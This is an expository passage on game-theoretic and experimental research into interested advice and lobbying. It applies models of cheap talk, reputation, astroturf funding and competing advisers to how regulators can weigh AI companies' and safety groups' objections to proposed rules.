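AI companies and safety groups usually expect to deal with the same officials again, so a false claim today could reduce their influence later. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985), the listener is unsure of the speaker's motives, and the speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. A hostile speaker also has a reason to do this, until it can gain more by using its reputation to make a lie believable.

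A company whose credibility is worth 30 in future dealings would tell the truth about a workable rule that costs it 10 but lie about one that costs it 50. Years of accurate comments on small technical rules are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the company is telling the truth about a bill that threatens its main business.

Reputation discourages false warnings only if the regulator eventually learns the truth, and a successful warning can prevent that. If she drops a rule because a company called it ruinous, nobody finds out what it would have cost. Bernhagen and Bräuninger assume in their main model that a false claim comes to light only if the rule goes into force, so the company risks its reputation only when its warning fails to stop the rule.

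A false forecast may also be an honest mistake. One lobbyist told Bernhagen and Bräuninger that some rules had turned out milder than feared because people had "overestimated it genuinely". A German public affairs executive told them that nobody would believe his side again if research institutes could refute its figures. Fear of losing credibility should restrain lobbyists more when outsiders can test their claims.

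### The honest adviser who keeps quiet

Concern for reputation can also make an honest adviser withhold a valid objection. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who has the same goals as the decision maker, but the decision maker suspects her of bias. She cares about her reputation only because she wants her advice to count in the future.

Consider an AI lab that shares the regulator's aims and has found a serious fault in one rule. The regulator thinks it equally likely that the lab is honest or that it is a blanket opponent. Half of all rules are harmful, and the lab's judgment of a rule is right 75% of the time. An honest lab reports its judgment, while a blanket opponent always objects. She later finds out whether the rule was harmful. Morris's formulas then give her new belief about the lab:

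| The lab's advice | What the rule turns out to be | Probability that the lab is honest (0.50 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Harmful | 0.43 |
| Objects | Workable | 0.20 |
| Supports the rule | Either | 1.00 |

The lab loses credibility by objecting to a rule, even when the rule is harmful. An honest lab objects to 75% of harmful rules and a blanket opponent objects to all of them, so a correct objection is still slightly more typical of the opponent. Supporting a harmful rule proves the lab is honest, because a blanket opponent would never support one.

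This loss of credibility weakens the lab's objection to the next rule. If the regulator is sure that the lab is honest, that objection raises her estimate of the probability of harm from 0.50 to 0.75. If she thinks there is only a 0.43 probability that the lab is honest, the same objection raises her estimate only to 0.57. A lab that cares enough about later rules may therefore choose not to object to this one.

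A safety group can face the same problem. Suppose it thinks most bills are adequate but has found a real gap in one. Groups that call every bill too weak would say the same about this one, so the safety group may keep quiet and save its credibility for something bigger. In both cases, blanket opponents discourage others from telling the truth.

Morris shows that an adviser who cares enough about the future conveys no information at all. An honest lab that approved everything to protect its reputation would make its approvals uninformative too. This happens only when the present decision is minor compared with later ones, so the information is lost when losing it does the least damage.

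A regulator who keeps track of past objections therefore learns something about which advisers are biased, and those advisers may restrain themselves, but honest ones may fall silent. Morris finds that any of these effects can dominate.

The result depends on the decision-maker knowing which way the adviser might be biased. In the simple two-message version, if she thinks a bias in either direction is equally likely, an honest adviser can tell the truth. A lab's concern for its reputation also favours honesty if the lab can prove afterwards what it knew when it objected. A lab with one valid objection should therefore attach the engineering data.

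*Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that unbiased experts sometimes take the unpopular side to improve their reputations. An expert who attacks a popular AI rule may be showing off her independence, so the regulator can't treat an unpopular position as proof of sincerity.

### Speaking to two audiences

A company that tells regulators a rule would ruin it may not want its investors to hear that claim. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, study a speaker who makes claims to two listeners that can't be checked and carry no direct penalty. One of their examples is a firm that wants a high bond rating from its raters and low wage demands from its union. In private, it would tell the raters that business is good and the union that business is bad, and neither should believe it. In public, a claim that helps the firm with one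 audience hurts it with the other, so it may tell the truth, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call "mutual discipline".

The rule that costs a company $50 million if harmful and $10 million if workable can show how this might apply to AI. Suppose that whenever the company says publicly that a rule would ruin it, investors raise its financing costs by $20 million. If the rule is harmful, objecting saves the company $50 million by averting the rule and costs it $20 million in financing, so it objects. If the rule is workable, objecting would save only $10 million and still cost $20 million, so the company admits that it can cope. The investors' reaction makes the objection credible, as paying for a $20 million study would, even though the statement itself is free to make.

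This depends on investors reacting. They have little reason to react if they expect the objection to block the rule, since a rule that never takes effect can't hurt the company. The discipline is strongest when the rule may well pass anyway, or when the claim reveals a weakness in the business that would remain without the rule.

Publicity can also destroy honest communication. A company might tell a regulator privately about a weakness in its safeguards because it wants help fixing it, but deny the weakness at a public hearing because customers are listening. Farrell and Gibbons call this "subversion" and compare it to a letter of recommendation, which may be less candid if its subject will read it. If every conversation were public, regulators would get better advice of some kinds but lose other kinds.

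A regulator can still compare what a company tells different audiences. If the company tells her that a rule would be devastating but tells investors that the effect would be small, she should doubt at least one of the statements. She should first check that both cover the same rule, period and part of the business, because a cost of 50 million dollars can make one product unprofitable and have little effect on a large company's total profits.

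The second audience may also be allies. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (Foster, 2020) analyses public gestures that are free and have no direct consequences, such as co-sponsoring a bill. These gestures can become credible if they alienate somebody else. A safety group that publicly opposes a restriction its donors love spends no money but risks losing their support.

### Signs of a credible objection

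A regulator can look for the following signs, each of which comes from a model and fails where that model's assumptions fail.

- The objection is costly. In Potters and van Winden's model, the expense must be more than the speaker would pay to stop a workable rule. Fear of a precedent raises that threshold.
- It is specific. Grossman points out that a doctor's claim to be the best in the world is hard to verify because it is not detailed enough. "This clause would require 400 extra test runs per release" gives her something to check.
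- It is checkable, and the evidence is complete. Milgrom's sceptical regulator can read missing evidence as bad news if she knows that it exists. In Dye's case, she doesn't know.
- It is conditional. In models of deterrence, a threat works only if the other side believes that complying will end it, and the same goes for an objection.
- It goes against the speaker's interest, as in Calvert's argument about biased advisers, provided that she knows what that interest is.
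- It is consistent across audiences. Farrell and Gibbons's mutual discipline requires that the audiences tempt the speaker to lie in opposite directions. Repeating a claim to two audiences that both want to hear it adds nothing.

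## Several advisers: rival firms, trade associations and safety groups

A regulator can usually hear from several parties about the same rule. In the example where 30 rules in 100 are harmful, suppose two AI companies each object to every harmful rule and to 30% of the workable ones. An objection from one company raises the probability that a rule is harmful to 0.59. If the companies object to workable rules for unrelated reasons, objections from both raise it to 0.83. But if they always object to the same workable rules, because the same clauses cost them both money, the probability stays at 0.59 after the second objection.

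An extra adviser can also make things worse, because what each party has reason to say may depend on who else is competing or speaking.

### An incumbent and its challengers

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator who must decide whether to approve a new technology. One firm, the incumbent, holds the existing market, and the entrants earn nothing from it. If she approves the technology, every firm launches a product that uses it, and the firm with the best product takes the whole market and earns a profit equal to that product's quality. The regulator also wants high quality, whichever firm supplies it, but she suffers an extra loss if the winning product is bad enough to harm the public. The firms know how good every product would be, while she knows only the odds. Each firm can send her a recommendation, which is cheap talk.

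The incumbent could lose a profitable market if the regulator grants approval, so it recommends approval only if it would win the new market with a better product than it sells now. In that case the regulator gains too, so she can trust the recommendation. An entrant has nothing to lose from approval, so it recommends approval whenever it would win, even if its product would be harmful.

Suppose there are four firms, an incumbent and three entrants, and each new product has an even chance of being better than the incumbent's current one. The firms have equal prospects, so the best new product belongs to an entrant three times in four, however good or bad it is. The regulator will therefore see an entrant supporting 75% of the technologies that would be an improvement and 75% of those that would not. The likelihood ratio is one, so she learns who would win but nothing about how good the winning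 product would be.

The incumbent's support is much better evidence, but she hears it less often as the number of firms grows. With n firms, the chance that at least one new product is an improvement is 1 − 0.5^n, and the chance that the best one belongs to the incumbent is 1/n. The chance of a credible endorsement is therefore

(1 − 0.5^n) / n

| Number of firms | Chance that the best new product is an improvement | Chance that the incumbent endorses approval | Share of improvements that the incumbent opposes |
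|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The incumbent is a perfect adviser when it has no competitors. When it has nine, it opposes every technology that would make things worse and 90% of those that would make things better, so it behaves almost like a blanket opponent. Its motives are the same in both cases, and it opposes more improvements only because a rival is more likely to profit from them.

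### Why the regulator's default matters

The effect of this advice depends on the regulator's default, which is what she would do without any advice. If her default is to refuse, only the incumbent's support can change her mind. With ten firms, she then approves the technology one time in ten, even though an improvement is almost certain. Only a regulator who was extremely afraid of harm would still refuse by default when an improvement is that likely. As long as her default is to refuse, each additional competitor leaves her worse off, and Callander and Li show that she would do best to give the incumbent a monopoly.

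If the regulator approves by default, she can learn from the entrants' silence. An entrant that expected to win would speak up, so if none does, the incumbent must be the likely winner. If the incumbent opposes approval anyway, its new product must be worse than its current one, so she refuses approval. She can believe the entrants' silence because they gain nothing by it.

This protects her less as competition grows. With four firms, an entrant would win in three-quarters of the cases where every new product is worse than the current one. That entrant supports approval, and she approves. She would have approved without any advice. The entrant's support only stopped the incumbent's objection from changing her mind, though an onlooker might think the entrant had persuaded her.

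The regulator's mistakes are also easier to see when she approves too much than when she refuses too much, because harm from an approved product is visible, while nobody gets to use a refused one. Callander and Li's main historical example is FM radio in the 1930s. RCA, the dominant radio company, told the US communications regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM radio and the then-new television. The regulator imposed restrictions that held FM back for well over a decade, and RCA profited when FM spread.

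The model's pessimistic result about competition depends partly on Callander and Li's assumption that firms stay silent if they would earn nothing whatever the regulator decides. Most of the firms that know the facts are in that position, so by telling the truth they would be lobbying for a rival's benefit. If three or more informed firms did speak, the regulator could in principle learn everything, because a single liar would contradict the others.

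They also consider some remedies. The regulator could promise the incumbent a temporary monopoly over the new technology, or let it buy the entrant with the best product, so that the firm she believes is also the firm that would win. In their model the incumbent pays nothing for the entrant, which they acknowledge would leave entrants with little reason to innovate.

### How well this fits AI

Callander and Li regard AI as perhaps the clearest case for their model, since mistakes may be hard to reverse and the firms know far more than officials do. The model fits AI less well in some other ways. Companies release most AI models without asking regulators for approval, so regulators usually decide whether to restrict a product that people already use. They can watch what it does, as they did with Uber. In Callander and Li's account, officials rejected Uber's arguments for ride-sharing, Uber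 operated anyway, and the officials changed the rules once they saw the benefits.

Several companies sell leading AI models side by side, so AI is also not a winner-take-all market. Callander and Li expect more firms to be credible in such a market, because more of them would have existing profits to lose. But each firm would base its recommendation on its own prospects, and the regulator would have to work out from these recommendations whether the technology was good overall.

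A more serious difficulty is that in the model, a product that earns the winner more is also better for the public. A more capable AI system could be both more profitable and more dangerous. An established lab's support for releasing it would then show that the lab expected to make money, but would be little evidence that the system was safe. The model also leaves out checkable evidence, such as the test results an AI company can show a regulator.

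Callander hopes elsewhere that firms in a politically divided AI industry would reveal more of what they know through lobbying. The firms would probably have to want different policies for this to happen. If they all want a weaker rule, several rivals may tell regulators no more than one would.

### Two advisers on the same side

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, study two advisers who know the same facts and speak in turn, each hearing what the other says. In their main numerical example, restated here for the incident-reporting deadline, the right deadline is between 0 and 30 days. One company wants a deadline 0.75 days longer than the regulator would choose, and the other wants one about 3.3 days longer.

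If she listens only to the milder company, she can tell apart four ranges (0 to 3, 3 to 9, 9 to 18 and 18 to 30 days), and her root-mean-square error is 2.7 days. If she listens only to the more biased company, the error is 5.5 days. When both companies' messages affect her decision, the lowest error she can achieve is 4.7 days, which is worse than listening to the milder company alone. The more biased company now determines where the longest range begins, which is at about 10 days instead of 18, and the shorter ranges shrink.

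She can get back to 2.7 days by ignoring the more biased company. Krishna and Morgan prove that, in their setting, a second adviser who leans the same way and is at least as biased never helps. They compare this to Gresham's law, with bad advice driving out good.

This result depends on both advisers knowing exactly the same facts, and Krishna and Morgan acknowledge that real experts don't. If two AI companies have each tested only their own models, each can tell a regulator something the other can't, even if they lean the same way. When several companies can answer a question equally well, such as whether a definition in a bill is workable, the regulator might as well ask only the most moderate one.

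### Two advisers on opposite sides

Now suppose a safety group wants a shorter deadline than the regulator does, and a company wants one that is 1.5 days longer than she does. Both know the right deadline. The group proposes a deadline first. If the company replies with one at least three days longer, the regulator adopts the company's proposal. Otherwise, she adopts the group's.

If the right deadline is 10 days, the company wants 11.5. If the group proposes 10, the company can accept that or push the deadline to 13. Both are 1.5 days from what it wants, so it has no reason to object. If the group exaggerates and proposes 8, the company can reply with 11.5 and get exactly what it wants. That leaves the group worse off than if it had told the truth, so it proposes 10.

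In Krishna and Morgan's construction, the regulator learns the right deadline exactly whenever it is under 27 days, however biased the group is. Even a company that wanted 10 extra days, and would tell her nothing useful if consulted alone, could keep the group honest about every deadline under 10 days.

The method fails if both sides are extreme enough. An adviser counts as an extremist here if its bias is at least half the range, or 15 days. Such a company would prefer the 30-day maximum to the right deadline, whatever that was. If the safety group is equally extreme in the other direction, the regulator learns nothing from either. Krishna and Morgan call this the "crossfire effect". The order of speaking can also matter. An extreme group can be useful if a more moderate company replies to it, but in their example the same pair conveys nothing if the extremist speaks last. The published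 version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan (2001), adds that when advisers lean in opposite directions, a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal may reveal the whole truth.

### One group always objects and the other always supports

If a trade association objects to all 100 rules and a safety group supports all 100, every docket contains the same two positions. The probability of harm stays at 0.3, and the regulator makes the same 30 mistakes she would have made without advisers. Taking the midpoint between the two positions doesn't help either, because each side chooses how extreme its position is.

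Suppose instead that each side is slightly selective. The association objects to every harmful rule and 90% of the workable ones, and the safety group supports every workable rule and 90% of the harmful ones. They disagree about 90 of the 100 rules, of which 27 are harmful. That is 30%, the same share as among all 100 rules, so she still learns nothing from their disagreement. Both object to three of the other ten rules, all harmful, and support the remaining seven, all workable. Their agreement is rare but completely reliable. It prevents only three of her 30 mistakes, since she would have adopted the seven workable rules anyway.

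### When a rule raises two issues

Most rules involve more than one question, which can make it much easier for a regulator to learn from biased advisers. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) shows that in such cases a regulator can learn everything two advisers know if their biases point in different directions.

Suppose a rule must set both the number of safety tests before a release and the deadline for reporting incidents. The company wants fewer tests than the regulator does but agrees with her about the deadline. The safety group wants a shorter deadline but agrees with her about the tests. She should ask the company about the deadline and the group about the tests. Each adviser then influences only the issue where it shares her goals, so neither gains by lying.

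Advisers' interests are seldom so neatly arranged, but Battaglini shows that for almost any pair of biases, the regulator can find a combination of tests and deadlines for each adviser about which that adviser has no reason to mislead her. In the published version, Battaglini (2002), this result holds even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large.

The regulator must know which way each adviser leans, and both advisers must know the facts on both issues. The two biases also must not lie along the same line. If a company wants every requirement loosened and a safety group wants every requirement tightened in the same proportions, they disagree only about how strict the rule should be, so the regulator loses the advantage of having two issues. A company that says which requirements it could accept restores some of that advantage.

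Battaglini illustrates the theory with the 1977 debate over the US Clean Air Act. Environmentalists supplied information about health and the car industry about jobs, and each side largely ignored the other's subject. Legislators learned a good deal, but the example fits the theory only loosely, because each side spoke about the issue it cared about most. In the model, the regulator relies on each adviser on the issues where the adviser's interests match her own.

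### Opponents who can prove things

Opposition between parties is more useful when they can produce evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. A sophisticated decision maker who knows what the parties want and what evidence bears on the question may not need competition, because she can treat any gap in one party's evidence as unfavorable to that party. If she lacks that knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

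Gentzkow and Kamenica's main condition is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known. That party must also be able to prove it. Having opponents in the debate therefore doesn't help when the only parties who can document a fact want it hidden. For example, a safety group would be glad to show that a rule is cheap to comply with, but the companies hold the cost records. A rival company might have similar records and still prefer not to publish them, because it would have to comply with the rule too.

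*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that two advocates, each rewarded when its own side wins, have a stronger reason to search for evidence than a single investigator does. An investigator who searches on both sides may find evidence for each that cancels out and leaves the decision unchanged, so it is hard to motivate him with a reward that depends on the decision. This supports hearing from partisans even when neutral experts are available, but only if both sides have the resources to search. Advocates may still hide evidence against their own case.

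### Trade associations

A trade association combines its members' views into one message, whose value depends on how the members decide what to say. Suppose an association has ten members, and each objects to every harmful rule and, for reasons specific to its own business, to 10% of the workable ones. Taken alone, an objection from any one member would raise the probability of harm to 0.81.

If an association of ten selective companies objects whenever at least one member does, it will object to about 65% of the workable rules. Its objection raises the probability of harm to only 0.40, which is too low for the regulator to drop a rule, so she ignores it. If the association instead objects only when most members do, it will almost never oppose a workable rule, and its objection will be better evidence than any single member's.

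A regulator who reads the association's letter may not know how its members reached their position. The letter may often reflect the view of the most worried member, because a member that a rule would hurt cares a lot about stopping it, while the others lose little by going along. Krishna and Morgan's result suggests that when members know the same facts, the regulator should listen to the most moderate one, but such a letter gives her the most worried member's view instead.

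When a trade association's members know different things, combining their views can hide the most useful facts. One company may already comply with a proposed testing rule at little cost, while another would have to rebuild its systems. If the association writes only that "industry" finds the rule unworkable, the regulator can't tell that the problem is confined to one kind of firm, so she can't write an exemption for it. An association can also help, by speaking for small companies that have no policy staff or by publishing average costs when no member wants its rivals to see its own. The regulator would learn more from the spread of those costs than from the average.

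### Groups that speak with somebody else's money

A company that the regulator doesn't believe may look for someone she does believe to make its case. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Astroturf*, study a firm that always wants the weakest possible policy, so the regulator learns nothing from its lobbying. Another group has mixed interests and lobbies only when it has a lot at stake, because lobbying costs money. This makes the group credible. The firm can destroy that credibility by secretly paying the group to lobby when it has less at stake.

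Suppose a harmful rule would cost a small-business group $50,000, a workable one would cost it $10,000, and objecting costs $20,000. Without outside money, the group objects only to harmful rules. If an AI company secretly pays $15,000 of the cost of objecting, the group will also object to workable rules, because it can spend $5,000 to avoid a $10,000 loss. If the regulator doesn't suspect the payment, she drops workable rules. If she does suspect it, she may dismiss objections to harmful rules that the group would have made without the payment.

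Astroturf campaigns, named after the artificial grass, imitate grassroots support. Lyon and Maxwell describe People for the West!, which called itself a grassroots campaign for western US communities. In 1992 it got 96% of its funding from corporate sponsors, including mining companies with an interest in a law that let them acquire public land for $5 an acre. A regulator who counted such a group and its sponsors as separate voices would mistake two objections with one cause for independent ones.

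The regulator can deter secret payments by investigating who funds whom, but this takes staff. She has to investigate more often when a group already leans strongly towards the firm's position, because a smaller payment is enough to get such a group to speak. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that firms should have to disclose this spending. Early drafts of the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 would have required it, but Congress removed those provisions before passing the law.

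Disclosure would not solve the whole problem, because even open payments can prevent a regulator from learning from a group's lobbying. In what Lyon and Maxwell call a "bear hug", a firm openly pays a group, often an opponent, either to lobby every time or never to lobby. The regulator then learns nothing from whether the group lobbies. This benefits the firm because its costs rise disproportionately as rules get stricter, so it prefers a moderate rule for certain to a gamble between a lax one and a severe one. An AI lab's grant to a safety group need not have this effect, because in the model the money has to determine whether the group lobbies on a particular issue, and general funding may not.

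The same reasoning applies to safety groups' donors. A donor who wants the strictest possible AI law, whatever the risks turn out to be, could pay a group to call an adequate bill too weak. The regulator would then have trouble telling which bills the group would have criticised without being paid to.

A firm can also quiet its critics by making its product safer. If voluntary improvements reduce the worst harm enough, a group may decide that lobbying for a strict rule is no longer worth the cost. The regulator loses the information the group's lobbying would have given her, but Lyon and Maxwell find that she is still better off than under a bear hug, because the worst outcome is less bad. They also expect firms to prefer this method when there are many groups, since a bear hug requires paying each group separately, while one improvement can quiet them all.

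## Laboratory experiments on interested advice

The theory of interested advice assumes that advisers say whatever serves them and that listeners take this into account. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying volunteers to play advice games in a laboratory. Outsiders almost never know what the adviser knew in real lobbying, but the experimenter knows exactly, so she can count the false warnings.

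### Senders tell more truth than they should, and receivers believe too much of it

Cai and Wang directly tested Crawford and Sobel's model in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003, published in 2006). The players, mostly UCLA undergraduates, played in anonymous pairs by computer. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the secret number. The sender earned most if the receiver chose a number above the secret one by a fixed amount, called the bias, which both players knew. Sessions ran for 20 to 31 rounds, and average earnings ranged from about $10 to $32, plus a $5 fee.

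The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two things move together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Sender's bias | Secret number and message: theory | Observed | Message and choice: theory | Observed | Secret number and choice: theory | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
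| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.21 |

The main prediction held, since every observed correlation fell as the bias rose, but the levels differed from those predicted. At a bias of 4, the messages should have carried no information, but receivers still learned something from them. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard.

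The extra honesty didn't help the receivers. At a bias of 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could expect about 72 points a round. The receivers in the experiment averaged 66, while the senders earned more than the theory predicted. When senders reported a 5, the secret number averaged 3.25, and 44% of the time it was 1. A careful receiver could have used that pattern to earn more, but these receivers took the messages too literally.

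Overcommunication persisted through 31 rounds of play. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same pattern among players in Taiwan, but play came closer to the theory when they cut the number of possible secrets from five to three. Some of the honesty beyond what the theory predicts may therefore come from players who haven't worked out how to lie profitably. A company's policy staff would probably show less of it, because they have months to think about a letter.

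*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) sums up 25 years of such experiments. The evidence supports the theory's prediction that less information gets through as the sender's and receiver's preferences diverge, but gives little or no support to its more exact predictions about messages and choices.

### Paying to send a message

In *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment*, Potters and van Winden (2000) tested whether a message becomes more believable when it costs money to send. Only the sender saw a disk, which was white with probability 2/3 and black with probability 1/3. The sender always wanted the responder to give way, but the responder gained from giving way only if the disk was black. A company objecting to a rule is in a similar position to the sender if a black disk stands for a harmful rule, a white disk for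 a workable one, and giving way for the regulator dropping the rule.

A message cost the sender either 0.5 or 1.5 guilders, depending on the session. Getting the responder to give way was worth 2 guilders to a sender with a white disk, so bluffing could be profitable at either price. In theory, a sender with a black disk should always pay to send a message, and a sender with a white disk should do so a quarter of the time.

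The players were 142 students in Amsterdam and 30 professionals, mainly public-affairs and public-relations officers, whom the experimenters recruited at conferences. In the ten rounds that the paper compares, students could expect to earn about 20 guilders and professionals about 80, roughly in line with their usual hourly pay.

| | Low price: theory | Observed | High price: theory | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
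| Sender pays for a message when the disk is black | 100% | 72% | 100% | 74% |
| Sender pays for a message when the disk is white | 25% | 54% | 25% | 37% |
| Responder gives way after a message | 25% | 27% | 75% | 52% |
| Responder gives way after no message | 0% | 7% | 0% | 7% |

Costly messages were informative, and more so at the higher price, but senders bluffed far more than they should have. At the rate they bluffed, a message raised the probability of a black disk from 33% to about 40% at the low price and 50% at the high one. Giving way was worthwhile for a responder only if that probability was at least 67%. Across all messages, responders who gave way lost money on average, even though they were right to think that messages were informative.

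The theory also failed to predict that bluffing would fall, from 54% to 37%, when the price of a message rose. It implies that price shouldn't change how often people bluff, because responders give way more readily to an expensive message and this offsets the cost. Potters and van Winden, in *Comparative statics of a signaling game*, had already compared the game-theoretic account with a simpler one in which people don't think strategically. The simpler account, with some learning from past rounds added, better predicted how behaviour changed with the payoffs. These results are mildly encouraging for a regulator, since they suggest that making objections more expensive deters false ones directly.

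On average, the professionals were no more honest than the students. When the disk was white, both groups sent messages 46% of the time. When it was black, and the responder also stood to gain, the professionals sent messages more often than the students (87% against 70%). Three of the 15 professional senders always paid for a message when the disk was black and never when it was white, which only 4% of the students did. Potters and van Winden connect this with a rule in lobbyists' codes of conduct, "never cheat or misinform". The other 12 professionals didn't follow the rule strictly, and most of the differences between the two groups disappear when the perfectly honest players are excluded.

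Even this difference between professionals and students is uncertain. An earlier working paper on the comparison, *The Performance of Professionals and Students in an Experimental Study of Lobbying*, concluded that the two groups didn't differ significantly or systematically. The published article uses one-sided tests with a 10% significance threshold, and it has only three sessions with professionals. As responders, the professionals interpreted messages no better than the students did.

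### Two senders who want opposite things

Krishna and Morgan showed that a regulator could in principle learn the exact truth from two advisers with opposite biases. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* with 320 students in Hong Kong, who played 30 rounds and earned about $16 on average. The right answer was a number between 0 and 100. One adviser wanted a choice 10 points too high and the other 10 points too low. In other sessions, the bias was 20 points each way. A comparison group had only one adviser.

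With a bias of 10, receivers' root-mean-square error was 9.7 points with two senders and 11.6 with one. With a bias of 20, the errors were 17.5 and 19.6. A receiver who knew nothing and always chose 50 would have an error of about 29. Advice from biased senders therefore helped a good deal, though it did not reveal the full truth, and it helped less when the bias was larger, as predicted.

Battaglini and colleagues report that the second sender made no statistically significant difference to the receivers' payoffs. But each condition had only four independent groups of players, and the errors were smaller with two senders at both levels of bias, so a modest benefit seems at least as likely as none.

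Battaglini and colleagues also found a "confusion effect" that the theory did not predict. When the two messages conflicted, receivers often ignored both and chose 50. With a bias of 20, about 11% of choices fell within half a point of 50, although the right answer was there only 0.5% of the time. An official who hears from a company that a bill is ruinous and from a safety group that it is toothless may likewise do whatever she would have done anyway. That is sensible if the company and the group say the same thing about every bill, because their messages then carry no information. In the experiment, the messages did contain information, and the receivers who chose 50 ignored it.

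Some receivers could only accept the first sender's proposal or keep a status quo of 50. With a bias of 10, they ended up with that sender's favourite outcome about 60% of the time, and their error was 11.5 points, compared with 9.7 for receivers with more freedom. An agency is in a similar position when it lacks the staff to write its own text and must accept or reject an industry draft.

In an experiment by Lai, Lim and Wang, receivers facing a simple decision with two dimensions learned more from two senders than from one. Battaglini and colleagues contrast this result with their own finding. It fits Battaglini's theory that a regulator can use each adviser on the issue where that adviser's interests match the regulator's.

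### Exaggeration that grows

Minozzi and Woon (2012), in *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*, also set two senders against each other, but each sender's exact bias was private. The receiver knew only that one wanted a choice up to 50 points too low and the other up to 50 points too high, on a 200-point scale. Groups at the University of Pittsburgh played 24 to 32 rounds. In some sessions, the instructions used neutral labels such as "Player A". In others, they used "Lobbyist A" and "the Legislator" and included a short introductory warning that lobbyists may have reasons not to tell the truth.

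The labels had little effect. Minozzi and Woon found that the "lobbyists" let their own bias shape their messages more than other senders did in the early rounds, after adjusting for how much each sender's past opponents had exaggerated. The difference disappeared by the end, and they found no significant effect in a simpler analysis without the adjustment.

Senders under both sets of labels exaggerated more as the rounds went by, and only 10 of the 66 sent their most moderate message after their most extreme one. Receivers mostly chose a number near the midpoint of the two messages, which is accurate only if the two exaggerations cancel. If the right answer is 10 and one message is 110 too high while the other is 70 too low, the midpoint is 30. These errors grew as the exaggerations did, leaving receivers worse off. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*,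 again found that exaggeration rose over time and that communication broke down.

Exaggeration does less damage if everyone knows how to interpret it. Casella, Kartik and colleagues, in *Communication in context*, studied promises in a game about trust and found that competition can change how a message is commonly understood. If every company calls every rule "devastating", experienced officials may take the word to mean "inconvenient", but companies will then have no word left for a rule that really would be devastating.

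### Evidence and silence

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2017) compared several forms of communication within one experimental design. They found that when information was verifiable, senders conveyed more of it and receivers responded to it more.

The argument that receivers should treat silence as bad news found less support in the laboratory. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders could disclose what they knew or stay silent. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average and adjusted how much they withheld to match.

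This is a weakness of disclosure that relies on suspicion alone. An official who interprets silence as these receivers did will not be suspicious enough of a company that leaves out test records, and would do better to ask for those records by name.

Who picks the evidence may matter less. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2018), a sender made a two-part claim, and the receiver could verify only one part. Receivers more often saw the sender's best evidence when the sender chose which part to reveal, but they didn't earn significantly more or less than when they chose for themselves. This is one stylized game, and a company choosing among thousands of test runs has far more room to be selective.

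### From the laboratory to a regulator's office

Most of the receivers were students, and they typically had to judge a number or the colour of a disk. Several other features of the games make them an uncertain guide to how a regulator would fare.

The experiments gave receivers unusually clear information about senders' payoffs. In Cai and Wang's experiment, receivers could look up on their screens what the sender would earn from every possible choice. A regulator has to guess how badly an AI company wants a rule gone, and this is her main difficulty when the company objects to everything. None of these games tested whether people can tell a blanket opponent from a selective critic with a long list of complaints. Senders also couldn't make a conditional objection and then face a redrafted rule.

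In the lobbying games, receivers learned the truth after every round, but a regulator who drops a rule may never learn it. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not sceptical enough of silence when they lacked repeated feedback, so a regulator may be worse than a practised volunteer at interpreting it. Regulators do have advantages that the volunteers lacked, including staff, months to decide and the power to ask follow-up questions.

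In Minozzi and Woon's 2012 experiment, a player could earn at most 67 cents in a round. Many people will give up 67 cents to avoid telling a lie, but we can't infer much from that about a company with $50 million at stake, whose letter passes through lawyers, lobbyists and executives before anyone signs it. On the other hand, the experimenters kept players anonymous and reshuffled the pairs, so senders, unlike real lobbyists, had no reputation to protect. An experiment of 10 to 32 rounds in an afternoon can't show how those pressures balance over years.

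The amount of honesty in these games is therefore the finding least likely to carry over to AI policy. The direction in which people respond to incentives is more likely to. When Potters and van Winden tripled the price of a message, bluffing fell by about 18 percentage points among students and 17 among professionals, although only one session of ten professionals faced the higher price.

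## Studies of public comments on US rules

Unlike laboratory experimenters, researchers who study real comments don't know what each commenter knew. They have the letters, the proposed rule and the final rule, and most have used these to measure whether an agency changed a rule in the direction a commenter wanted. This measures the commenter's influence, not what the agency learned. If a company objected to all 100 of an agency's proposals and frightened it into weakening every one, the agency would still not know which 30 were harmful. If another company objected to exactly those 30, its comments would be informative, but an agency that had already made up its mind would change none of them.

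### Whose comments come before changes

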